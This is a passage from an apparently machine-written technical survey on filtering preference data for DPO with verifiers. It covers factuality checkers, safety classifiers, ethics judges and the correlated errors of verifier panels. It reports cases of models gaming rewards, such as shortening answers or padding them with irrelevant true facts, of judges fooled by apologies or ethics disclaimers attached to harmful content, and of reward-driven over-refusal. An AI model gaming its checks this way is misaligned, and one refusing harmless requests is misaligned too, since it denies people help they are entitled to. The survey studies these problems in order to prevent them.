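The mining verifier selected the pairs without input from GPT-4o. Dropping conditions 3 and 4 made no significant difference, as measured by GPT-4o. The random pairs did much worse, so most of the gain came from ranking the summaries by utility.

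The main model, which the team trained separately, wrote summaries for 120 prompts from 20 new patients. According to the mining verifier, its rate of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% before training to 1.9% after, a drop of 82%. According to GPT-4o, the rate fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, a drop of 45%. Some of the difference between these drops probably arises because the model learned what the mining verifier accepts, but the two measurements also relied on different evidence. The verifier searched the patient's whole record, while GPT-4o was given only the excerpts in the prompt.

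Human readers also preferred the new summaries. Two researchers who specialise in clinical text each compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote which. Of their 100 judgements on factual faithfulness, 56 favoured the trained model, 18 favoured the original and 26 favoured neither. Their agreement was only fair to moderate (kappa of 0.36 to 0.41), and neither was a practising clinician.

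The improvement was smaller for 1,000 patients from a later version of the hospital database. The mining verifier's rate fell by about half, from 1.9% to 0.9%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%.

### Why checking facts alone makes answers worse

A model can avoid false statements most easily by making fewer statements. An answer with one correct fact is as precise as one with fifty, and is much easier to write. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that the more accurate response in a preference pair tends to be shorter, because it lacks the other's false statements. A model trained on such pairs with DPO may then learn to write short answers instead of accurate ones.

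In one experiment, researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten responses to each prompt, then trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision, without controlling for length. Average precision on six sets of factual questions rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of correct facts per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

The DPO stage that followed used the two responses with the largest difference in precision, provided the difference was above 0.1 and the lengths were within 10% of each other. This brought precision up to 68% and correct facts to 25.7 per answer, but GPT-4o rated these answers better than the original model's only 38% of the time.

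Matching the lengths had left another way to score well, which was to write true things that nobody had asked about. In an early experiment with reinforcement learning, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney, then filled the rest of the answer with correct facts about immigration law. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured the problem by changing what the model earned rewards for:

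| What the reward measured | Precision | Correct facts per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of correct facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding the number of correct facts improved both measures of factuality but made the answers less useful. Adding a judge of overall quality mostly solved this problem, though it slightly reduced precision. A filter needs a similar check, because a verifier given only isolated claims cannot assess whether they answer the question. VERI-DPO is less prone to this problem because the patient's record limits what a summary can be about. Its human readers also judged the trained model better at preserving important medical information, by 47 judgements to 20.

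### How many false claims get through?

Passing a false claim usually does more harm than rejecting a true one. A wrongly rejected claim may cost the developer a sound pair. A false claim that passes can end up in a chosen response, where DPO makes it more likely. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, measure this error with the false support rate, which is the share of unsupported claims that a verifier labels as supported. They compared verifiers on two benchmarks:

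| Verifier | VeriFastScore benchmark | FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE, which searches for every claim | 64% | 66% |
| VeriFastScore, which searches by sentence | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 42% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.8 would probably do better with a search tool, and so would newer models. But even the best systems in the comparison passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. If 20% of responses contain one false claim, and a verifier passes 42% of those and 90% of the sound responses, about 10% of the responses it passes will contain a false claim. That is about half the original rate, and the false claims that remain are likely to be the plausible ones.

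EAVer is a small model trained to run the whole fact-check itself. It groups claims about the same person or event, searches only when its confidence is low, and keeps short notes that it can reuse for related claims. It needed about three searches per response, compared with nearly 16 for the earlier system that used the fewest and 107 for SAFE.

The verifier's confidence was a poor predictor of its accuracy. Its verdicts were correct for 85% of the claims it rated high-confidence, 67% of the medium ones and 80% of the low ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that familiar claims prompt vague searches, while obscure names lead to precise ones. For instance, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both 1921 and 1922, because he received the 1921 prize in 1922. A developer who sends only the low-confidence claims to human checkers would miss the medium-confidence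 ones, where the verifier was wrong most often.

### Safety classifiers and written policies

A safety verifier can be a classifier or a general language model given a written policy. Developers train a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe, and it returns a label or a risk score. Arif and colleagues filtered their pairs with two such classifiers, LlamaGuard-3 and the Perspective API. Classifiers run quickly and take little compute, but developers normally have to retrain them to change what counts as dangerous. With a written policy, the developer can change a rule by editing the text, and the verifier can name the rule that a response broke. However, the model may apply the wording differently than the developer intended.

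Ready-made safety models disagree about what counts as harmful. *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes a test by Fasching and Lelkes on 1.3 million generated sentences. Some of these used a slur in a friendly statement, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful whatever the context, while other systems seemed to judge the sentence by its overall sentiment. A developer who uses one of these models as a filter adopts its way of judging such sentences, unless a written policy settles the question.

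A filter that checks only which response is safer would let through pairs like the burglary one, so Arif and colleagues set an absolute limit on the chosen response's risk. In their experiments on harmful requests, however, LlamaGuard-3 both selected the pairs and graded the trained model, so the results would not reveal a type of harm that LlamaGuard-3 misses.

Wording can also sway comparisons. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) paired each response in their dataset with a copy that was identical except for an apology at the start. One copy begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supplies the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The two versions are equally unsafe, so a good judge should rate them as tied. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o by 83. Command R preferred the version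 without the apology by 49 points, and only Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points, a smaller but still substantial effect. The 11 judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less susceptible. A verifier with this weakness could mark a response that apologises and then gives harmful content as chosen, which would teach the target model to do the same.

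An ethical disclaimer at the end of a harmful response can lead a judge model to accept it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request in Telugu for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the permission of the person it depicts. One model gave step-by-step instructions and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge model rated the response acceptable and cited the ethics section as a reason.

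The judges in *Safer or Luckier?* agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62 to 71% of comparisons overall and on fewer than 60% of those about self-harm. They may have disagreed partly because the annotators had special training and a detailed rubric, while the judges had less explicit guidance. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, instead of which response is safer. A filter can do this by checking each response against one rule at a time.

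### When the verifier likes refusals too much

A safety verifier passes nearly all refusals, but it may reject some helpful answers to harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs about such requests, and the chosen response helps in 900 and refuses in 100. If the verifier passes every refusal but rejects 40% of the helpful answers, 640 pairs remain. Filtering alone has then raised the share of pairs that reward refusing from 10% to nearly 16%.

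Rewarding a model only for safety can teach it to refuse too many requests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards only for responses that a safety classifier approved. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. When the reward also penalised excessive refusals, its safety score still rose from about 60 to over 97, without the over-refusal. Filtering data with a safety classifier also favours refusals, but less strongly, because a filter can only choose among responses that already exist.

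General language models also tend to overrate ethical refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared how model judges and human users rated ethical refusals, which cite harm or norms, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as a lack of live data. The judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but not technical ones. Pasch calls this a moderation bias. It could affect many preference pairs, since most of the models tested in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) justify their refusals on ethical grounds.

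Users can react badly to refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared cases where the same model refused one prompt but answered a nearly identical one. In seven of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. All the prompts carried some sign of risk, so some of the refusals were presumably right. Kireyev also cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, against a usual win rate of 36%.

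One remedy is to judge separately whether the response refuses and whether the request deserved a refusal, which a single safety score combines. Models detect refusals well. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), two model judges agreed closely with a human annotator on 1,540 responses (kappa above 0.89). A keyword search can handle the easy cases. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) labels a short reply containing "can't help" as a refusal, and passes longer replies that mix refusal phrases with other content to a model judge. Deciding whether the request deserved a refusal requires judging only the prompt. If the prompt is harmless and the chosen response refuses, the pipeline can discard the pair or consider swapping the label, however safe the refusal is.

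Even when refusing is right, some refusals are better than others. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that included an explanation and offered an alternative. Preference pairs made of two refusals can teach that difference, but a verifier that scores only safety would give both the same score.

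### Ethics has no answer key

An ethics verifier is typically a general language model with a list of principles in its instructions. It reads the prompt and both responses, decides which principles apply, and scores each response or picks the one that follows them better. Some cases are easy, such as when a principle forbids helping to defraud people and a response drafts a fake message from a bank.

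In other cases, two principles conflict. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to respond when a friend shares a conspiracy theory. One response recommends calmly explaining why the theory is wrong and offering trustworthy sources. The other recommends avoiding an argument, showing empathy and asking questions. The first response is better by the principle of truthfulness, and the second by the principle of avoiding conflict. Listing both principles does not rank them, so the verifier has to decide which matters more.

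An ethics verifier's accuracy is hard to define. Clinicians could check VERI-DPO's verifier against a patient's notes, but ethical labels record what particular people thought. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained to predict moral judgements from 1.75 million examples. Most of the examples came from educated crowd workers in the United States. A verifier that matches such labels 95% of the time predicts those workers' judgements well, but people elsewhere may still disagree with it.

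The same survey covers studies that repeated the Moral Machine experiment with models. The original experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Larger models generally agreed with the average human preference, but where people were divided, the models chose the same side almost every time. Their answers also depended on the language of the prompt, and matched those of its speakers well for some languages and poorly for others.

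Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a moral foundations questionnaire, which measures how much weight someone gives to values such as fairness, loyalty and authority. The models differed from one another and from a nationally representative group of people. The differences grew as the models became more capable, so a stronger verifier is not necessarily more representative. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys and found that the models understated the differences between cultures and leaned towards liberal Western values. The models it tested include GPT-2, which is far too old to indicate much about current models.

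A verifier's written reasons may be persuasive even when another prompt would have produced a different verdict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice as highly as that of professional ethicists, or higher. It also cites evidence that models' verdicts on specific cases conflict with the principles those models endorse, and that their justifications change with the apparent identity of the person asking.

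### Should a filter exclude contested pairs?

A filter can reject clear violations, such as the fake bank message, with little controversy. Pairs on which informed people disagree are harder to handle, and they are also hard to find. If models choose nearly unanimously where people are split, a verifier may be as confident about a contested pair as about a clear one. Labels from several people with different backgrounds are a better way to identify contested pairs than the verifier's confidence.

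There is a good argument for excluding contested pairs. Training on a single verdict treats a 55 to 45 split as though everybody agreed, and which side wins may depend on who happened to label the pair. Leaving the pair out at least avoids teaching an arbitrary preference to a model that may have millions of users.

But on the topics left out, the model keeps whatever leanings it had before preference training, so excluding pairs does not make it neutral. Exclusion can also affect some groups more than others. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* discusses how moderation models struggle to distinguish abuse from slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. If a filter rejects every response containing such a word, the chosen responses used to train the target model may include no examples of these groups' own usage. A rule that requires broad agreement has a similar effect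 on minority views, since the majority can outvote the minority on every pair.

Excluding every disputed pair would also remove a lot of data, including many pairs that raise no ethical question. Pan, Yu and colleagues report that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with several human verdicts per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2. Much of this disagreement was about length, format or unclear requests rather than moral values.

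The alternative is to keep a contested pair and train on the strength of the preference. FGD-Align combines the annotators' verdicts into a number $\mu$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means an even split. It then uses the loss given earlier for a pair with every annotator's verdict recorded, with $\mu$ in place of $p$ and $m$ as the margin between the two implicit rewards. For a single pair, this loss is lowest when $m = \log(\mu/(1-\mu))$. If $\mu$ is 0.7, training widens the margin only to about 0.85. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so the model learns to favour neither response. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin in both cases.

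Pan, Yu and colleagues tested this method on MultiPref. On 200 pairs where annotator agreement was high, it matched the annotators' preference 90% of the time, compared with 79.5% for ordinary DPO trained on majority votes. On prompts where annotators disagreed, the model also gave more varied answers than the DPO model.

Varied answers do not guarantee fair treatment of minorities, and FGD-Align computes $\mu$ in a way that underweights dissenters. It ranks annotators by how close they are to the group's consensus and gives most of the weight to those in the middle of the ranking. With four annotators and the published settings, the one furthest from the consensus gets a weight of about 7%, compared with 25% in a plain average. A developer who adopts soft labels to protect minority views would do better to use the plain average, or to average within each group of annotators first.

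A developer could also label the data separately for each group of users. *Verification and Co-Alignment via Heterogeneous Consistency for Preference-Aligned LLM Annotations* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2026) combines a large language model with a small specialised one guided by a few examples of a user's own preferences. Where the two models disagree, the method revises the label to fit those examples. Across eight language-understanding datasets, the rate at which the models agreed was a good indicator of label accuracy. Applied to ethics, which has no universal answer key, the method would give each group its own key, but the developer would still have to decide which key to use when a single model serves every group.

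## Does requiring several verifiers to agree remove more errors?

A single verifier lets through many faulty pairs. Even the best fact-checkers in the comparison above passed more than a third of unsupported claims. Requiring several verifiers to approve each pair can sharply reduce the share of faulty pairs that get through if the verifiers make different mistakes. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the actual reduction is much smaller than if their errors were independent.

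### If the verifiers err independently

Suppose each of $n$ verifiers passes a faulty pair with probability $a$ and a sound pair with probability $b$, and one verifier's mistake on a pair says nothing about whether the others will make it too. The number of approvals then follows a binomial distribution. A faulty pair gets at least $k$ approvals with probability

$$P_{\text{faulty}} = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, a^{j} (1-a)^{n-j}$$

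where $\binom{n}{j}$ counts the ways to choose which $j$ verifiers approve. Putting $b$ in place of $a$ gives $P_{\text{sound}}$. If a fraction $f$ of the pairs was faulty to begin with, the share of faults after filtering is

$$f' = \frac{f\,P_{\text{faulty}}}{f\,P_{\text{faulty}} + (1-f)\,P_{\text{sound}}}$$

The denominator is the retention rate.

Suppose 25% of the pairs in a dataset are faulty, and four verifiers err independently, each passing 20% of faulty pairs and 90% of sound ones. Exactly three of them approve a faulty pair with probability $4 \times 0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.0256$, and all four do with probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. Requiring at least three approvals therefore lets through 2.7% of faulty pairs.

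| Rule | Faulty pairs admitted | Sound pairs admitted | Data kept | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 20% | 90% | 73% | 6.9% |
| Two of four | 18% | 99.6% | 79% | 5.7% |
| Three of four | 2.7% | 95% | 72% | 0.9% |
| Four of four | 0.16% | 66% | 49% | 0.08% |

Requiring three of four verifiers to approve a pair keeps about as much data as using one verifier and leaves about a seventh of the faults. Out of 100,000 pairs, requiring all four to approve removes another 640 faulty pairs but also about 21,900 sound ones, or 34 sound pairs for each faulty one. That might be worthwhile for pairs that could teach dangerous behaviour, but hardly for pairs with small factual errors.

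Unanimous approval is easier to analyse in odds, as in *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable checks. Each independent approval multiplies the odds that a pair is sound by $b/a$, here 4.5. Four approvals raise the odds from 3:1 to about 1,230:1. The share of approved pairs that are faulty therefore falls exponentially with the number of verifiers, the kind of result the MPV abstract reports.

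If the verifiers' errors are independent, a developer could also remove more faults while keeping more data by adding verifiers without requiring all of them to agree. Requiring five of eight to agree leaves 0.35% faults and keeps 75% of the data, which is better on both measures than requiring three of four.

### When some pairs fool every verifier

Some faults are hard for any model to spot, such as a false claim that many websites repeat. Suppose all four verifiers pass the same 5% of faulty pairs, while each verifier's overall false-pass rate stays at 20%. Each verifier must then pass about 15.8% of the remaining faulty pairs, since $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.158 = 0.20$. If their errors on those remaining pairs are independent, all four approve a faulty pair with probability $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.158^4$, or about 5.1%, compared with 0.16% if all their errors were independent.

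| Rule | Faults left, independent errors | Faults left, 5% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Three of four | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Four of four | 0.08% | 2.5% |

Requiring all four verifiers to agree now leaves about thirty times as many faults as the independent calculation predicts. This is slightly worse than requiring three of four, because the extra approval removes almost a third of the sound pairs but none of the faulty pairs that all the verifiers approve. Adding more verifiers makes this worse, and a rule requiring ten out of ten would keep 27% of the data, of which 4.6% would be faulty.

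Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out a more general version, in which every wrong answer has its own probability of passing a verifier. Each check removes mostly the wrong answers that are easy to catch, so those left for later checks are harder to catch. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are wrong, each check passes 30% of wrong answers on average, and the correlation between two checks is 0.3. Of the answers that pass five unanimous checks, 4.7% are wrong, about twenty times the share under independence. If the checks also reject some correct answers, adding more checks can lower the share of correct answers among those that pass. In another example, that share peaks at 79% with five checks and drops to 62% with twenty.

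Han tested the theory only on simulated data, and the theory treats all the checks as coming from one family with shared blind spots. The lower limit on the error rate doesn't depend on those details, though. If some fixed share of faulty pairs passes every available verifier, adding more of these verifiers won't remove those pairs. The "mild assumptions" behind the exponential result in *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* must therefore include some limit on shared errors.

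The correlation between pairs of verifiers is not enough to locate that floor. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that groups of three or more models can have identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often they all fail together. The false passes of the four verifiers above have a pairwise correlation of 0.21; 5.1% of faulty pairs pass all four, and unanimity leaves 2.5% faults. If the same correlation came from faults that vary smoothly in difficulty (a beta distribution), only 2.0% of faulty pairs would pass all four, and unanimity would leave 1.0% faults. To find out how much unanimity achieves, a developer has to count the known faults that all the verifiers pass.

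### How alike are models' mistakes?

Chen counted joint failures directly for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%.

How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the question format. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, every model failed on ten of them. A verifier usually chooses between a few verdicts, so its task looks more like the multiple-choice version, where lucky guesses alone make it unlikely that every model fails.

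But models can also agree on a wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. This makes little difference for filtering, because an error that all the verifiers accept gets through whatever the reason they accept it.

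Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure is

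$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement between the models' answer probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Better verifiers should still pass fewer faults individually, but a group of them may gain less from voting than a group of weaker ones.

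### Nine judges, about two votes

The most direct evidence on panels comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For two of these, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A factuality verifier does something similar with a claim and a piece of evidence. For the third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations better fits a story. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

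For each judge, Kohli recorded which items it got wrong, then averaged the correlation between these records over all pairs of judges. If that average is $\bar\phi$ and there are $k$ judges, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

A panel's effective votes are the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's. On MNLI, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges gave 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6, and the first five already supplied 1.96.

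| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single judge | Predicted majority accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Of the four datasets, RewardBench is the closest to filtering training data because it consists of preference pairs with known answers, and it also has the fewest effective votes. The best single judge beat the panel on three datasets and practically tied with it on MNLI, where removing any one of six judges would have made the panel more accurate. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard algorithm that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

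All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the others. If judges of this quality had made independent errors, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the unanimous items, not 9.1%. Keeping only unanimous items would have cut the error rate from 28% to 9% but discarded two thirds of the items.

Some of these errors come from ambiguous questions. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those fell in the third of the dataset where the human labels were most divided. But ambiguity can't explain all of the errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of the human labels agreed.

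A developer without a labelled sample doesn't know which of the nine judges to trust, and using a panel at least avoids picking a bad one. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions. Its panel had a similarly low 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. A panel with few effective votes can therefore still be useful, but its size is a poor guide to its reliability.

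### What agreement costs in practice

*Theoria* (2026) reports an example of the trade-off. A model answered 185 very difficult exam questions, 155 of them correctly. The paper compared three methods of deciding which answers to approve. One checked the reasoning step by step. In the other two, Claude Opus or OpenAI's Codex read the whole answer and gave a confidence score. Each method approved 105 answers.

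| Approvals required | Answers kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 83.8% |
| One of three | 140 | 89.3% |
| Two of three | 109 | 93.6% |
| Three of three | 67 | 97.0% |

If the methods had been independent, all three would have approved about 38 correct answers and fewer than one wrong one. They actually approved 65 correct answers and two wrong ones. Two wrong answers are too few to conclude much from, but the 65 correct ones show a benefit of correlation that the binomial calculation leaves out. Verifiers also tend to agree about which answers are good, probably because some are easier to check, so requiring unanimity can keep much more data than it would if they were independent. That data may overrepresent easy cases.

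In other settings, unanimity performs badly. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for detecting bad citations, tested three ways of combining lookups in three databases:

| Databases that must confirm the citation | Faulty citations admitted | Genuine citations admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 75% | 95% |
| Two of three | 58% | 80% |
| Three of three | 17% | 27% |

If a quarter of the citations were faulty, the three-of-three rule would keep only about a quarter of all citations and lower the faulty share from 25% to just 17%. It does poorly because a database may not contain a genuine paper, and the rule treats that gap as an objection. A tool that combined the lenient rule with a search for direct contradictions did far better, catching 82% of faulty citations while rejecting 5% of genuine ones. When filtering preference pairs, a verifier that finds no evidence could abstain, as the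 judges in MIRA can, instead of objecting.

### Verifiers that check different things

The binomial calculation above assumes that every verifier can catch every fault. It no longer applies if each verifier checks a different criterion, as in MPV, even when their errors are independent. At the rates above, if a pair's only fault is a false claim, the factuality verifier passes it 20% of the time, and each of the other three passes it 90% of the time, as it would a sound pair.

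Under the three-of-four rule, the pair is kept if the other three verifiers all approve ($0.9^3 = 0.729$), regardless of the factuality verifier's output. It is also kept if the factuality verifier and exactly two of the others approve ($0.2 \times 0.243 = 0.049$). The total probability is 78%, compared with 2.7% when all four check for the same fault. If every fault in the dataset were of this kind, the three-of-four rule would reduce the share of faulty pairs only from 25% to 21%.

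Requiring all four verifiers to agree admits the faulty pair 15% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.729$), and 6.9% of the pairs kept are faulty. The factuality verifier alone would leave the same share, because the other three reject sound and faulty pairs at the same rate. Those three discard 27% of the data that the factuality verifier would have kept, without lowering the share of factual faults. They are included to catch other kinds of fault, but each of those kinds also has only one verifier that detects it.

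The remedy described earlier works better: use several verifiers per criterion and require a pass on every criterion. With three verifiers per criterion and a two-of-three vote within each, the filter admits the pair with the false claim 9.6% of the time. It keeps 69% of the data, of which 3.4% is faulty. This takes twelve verifiers instead of four, and the calculation again assumes independent errors. If a developer can run extra verifiers for only some criteria, they are most useful where faults are common or dangerous.

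This is a property of voting rules over specialised verifiers, and nobody has shown it to be a flaw in MPV. MPV's verifiers may overlap more than their names suggest. For example, a trustworthiness verifier might also notice a false claim. If the three other verifiers each passed factual faults 60% of the time instead of 90%, a three-of-four rule would admit 30% of those faults instead of 78%. MPV may also have used a threshold that gives each verifier a veto.

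### What makes errors less alike?

Using models from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. In SynthAVE, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a smaller difference on MNLI, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The highest correlation for any pair, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

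Giving verifiers different evidence can help more. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, separated the two effects. In their simulations, an AI agent proposes an action such as changing a database's structure, and two verifier calls must both approve it. The verifiers see a copy of the system's current state, which may be out of date. The second call used either the same model or a different one, and either the same source of information or an independent one. These are the shares of unsafe proposals that both calls approved:

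| | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced false approvals by about 41 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by 11. The gap is partly due to the test design, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the shared source out of date in many cases. When every source was out of date, even two different models with different sources approved 41% of unsafe proposals. The independent source also made the verifiers more likely to reject safe actions, and one model wrongly rejected 27% of them, up from 12%. In a second test on financial questions, the independent source didn't help. The verifiers were small models that handled the task poorly, and one rejected every answer.

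*FinVeriQA* (2026), which also covers financial questions, did find a benefit. The researchers altered numbers in the passages that a model used to answer. A checker that saw the same altered passage flagged 35% of Mistral-7B's answers, while one with evidence from an independent source flagged 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the rates were 68% and 90%. The checker with the shared passage flagged no answer that the other missed. In a preference pipeline, two factuality verifiers that read the same search results would have the same weakness, so one might search the web while the other consults a curated reference work.

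Better evidence doesn't help a verifier that misreads it. In one test in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and more elaborate searching did not improve accuracy. The remaining errors arose after the search, when the model judged the evidence or the system validated its verdict. If several verifiers misread a passage in the same way, they may misread a second source too.

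Giving judges tools such as web search and code execution has had mixed results. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested these tools on preference pairs, including pairs of long factual answers where they had planted errors in one response. Fact-checking by web search raised the accuracy of a simple GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%, but a GPT-4o judge with more detailed instructions improved only from 78% to 80%. These accuracy figures do not show whether judges with tools make different mistakes from judges without them, which is what matters for a vote.

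Verifiers can also differ in method. In *Theoria*, the step-by-step checker and the two whole-answer judges each approved between seven and nine wrong answers, but all three approved a wrong answer on only two questions. *MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026) combines three agents that use different evidence sources, thresholds and criteria. It accepts a reference automatically only if all three agree, and sends ambiguous cases to a person. It accepted none of 1,280 fabricated references. Dong and colleagues calculate a false-pass rate of at most 0.0024% by assuming independent errors. Zero failures in 1,280 trials is consistent with that figure, but also with a rate about a hundred times higher. It is also far easier to check from outside records whether a reference exists than whether an answer is ethical.

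Another approach is to examine disagreements instead of counting votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the step where several models' reasoning diverges and have another model compare the evidence for each branch. They train that model on cases where the majority was wrong, because models otherwise tend to side with the majority. The method was up to five percentage points more accurate than majority voting on reasoning benchmarks. It can choose a correct answer that only a minority of models reached, but it cannot catch a mistake that every verifier makes, because there is no disagreement to examine.

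For those cases a developer needs a check from outside the group, usually from people. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli drew the labels at random from each item's pool of 100, which removes any bias that one person would carry across items. People also miss errors. On the long factual answers that Findeis and colleagues tested, human annotators identified the better response 77% of the time when they did not call a tie, slightly less often than the best judges with web search. Human checks are probably most useful on a random sample of the pairs that every verifier approved, because people who review only disagreements will never see a mistake that all the verifiers share.

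## Does filtering improve the trained model?

Filtering can improve a trained model, but many filters make it worse. MPV's abstract reports fewer needless refusals after filtering, and VERI-DPO's summaries contained fewer contradicted claims, but in both cases the developers were testing their own pipeline. Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions.

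### Thirteen ways to clean the same data

Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets, ranging in size from HelpSteer2, with 8,677 training pairs, to Anthropic-HH, with 160,800. On each cleaned version, they trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO. They compared the result with a model trained the same way on the full dataset, using a reward model not used for cleaning to score both models' answers.

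The methods find doubtful pairs in eight ways. One flags a pair if GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher. Another flags the pairs with the lowest average margins across eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. Two use a committee of six public reward models; one flags a pair if all six score the rejected response higher, and the other if more than half do. Two ignore the responses and keep 6,000 prompts, either those with the most topic tags or those with the most varied tags. The last two measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict a response, since a response that the prompt barely helps to predict may not answer it. One measures this for the chosen response, and the other compares the two responses.

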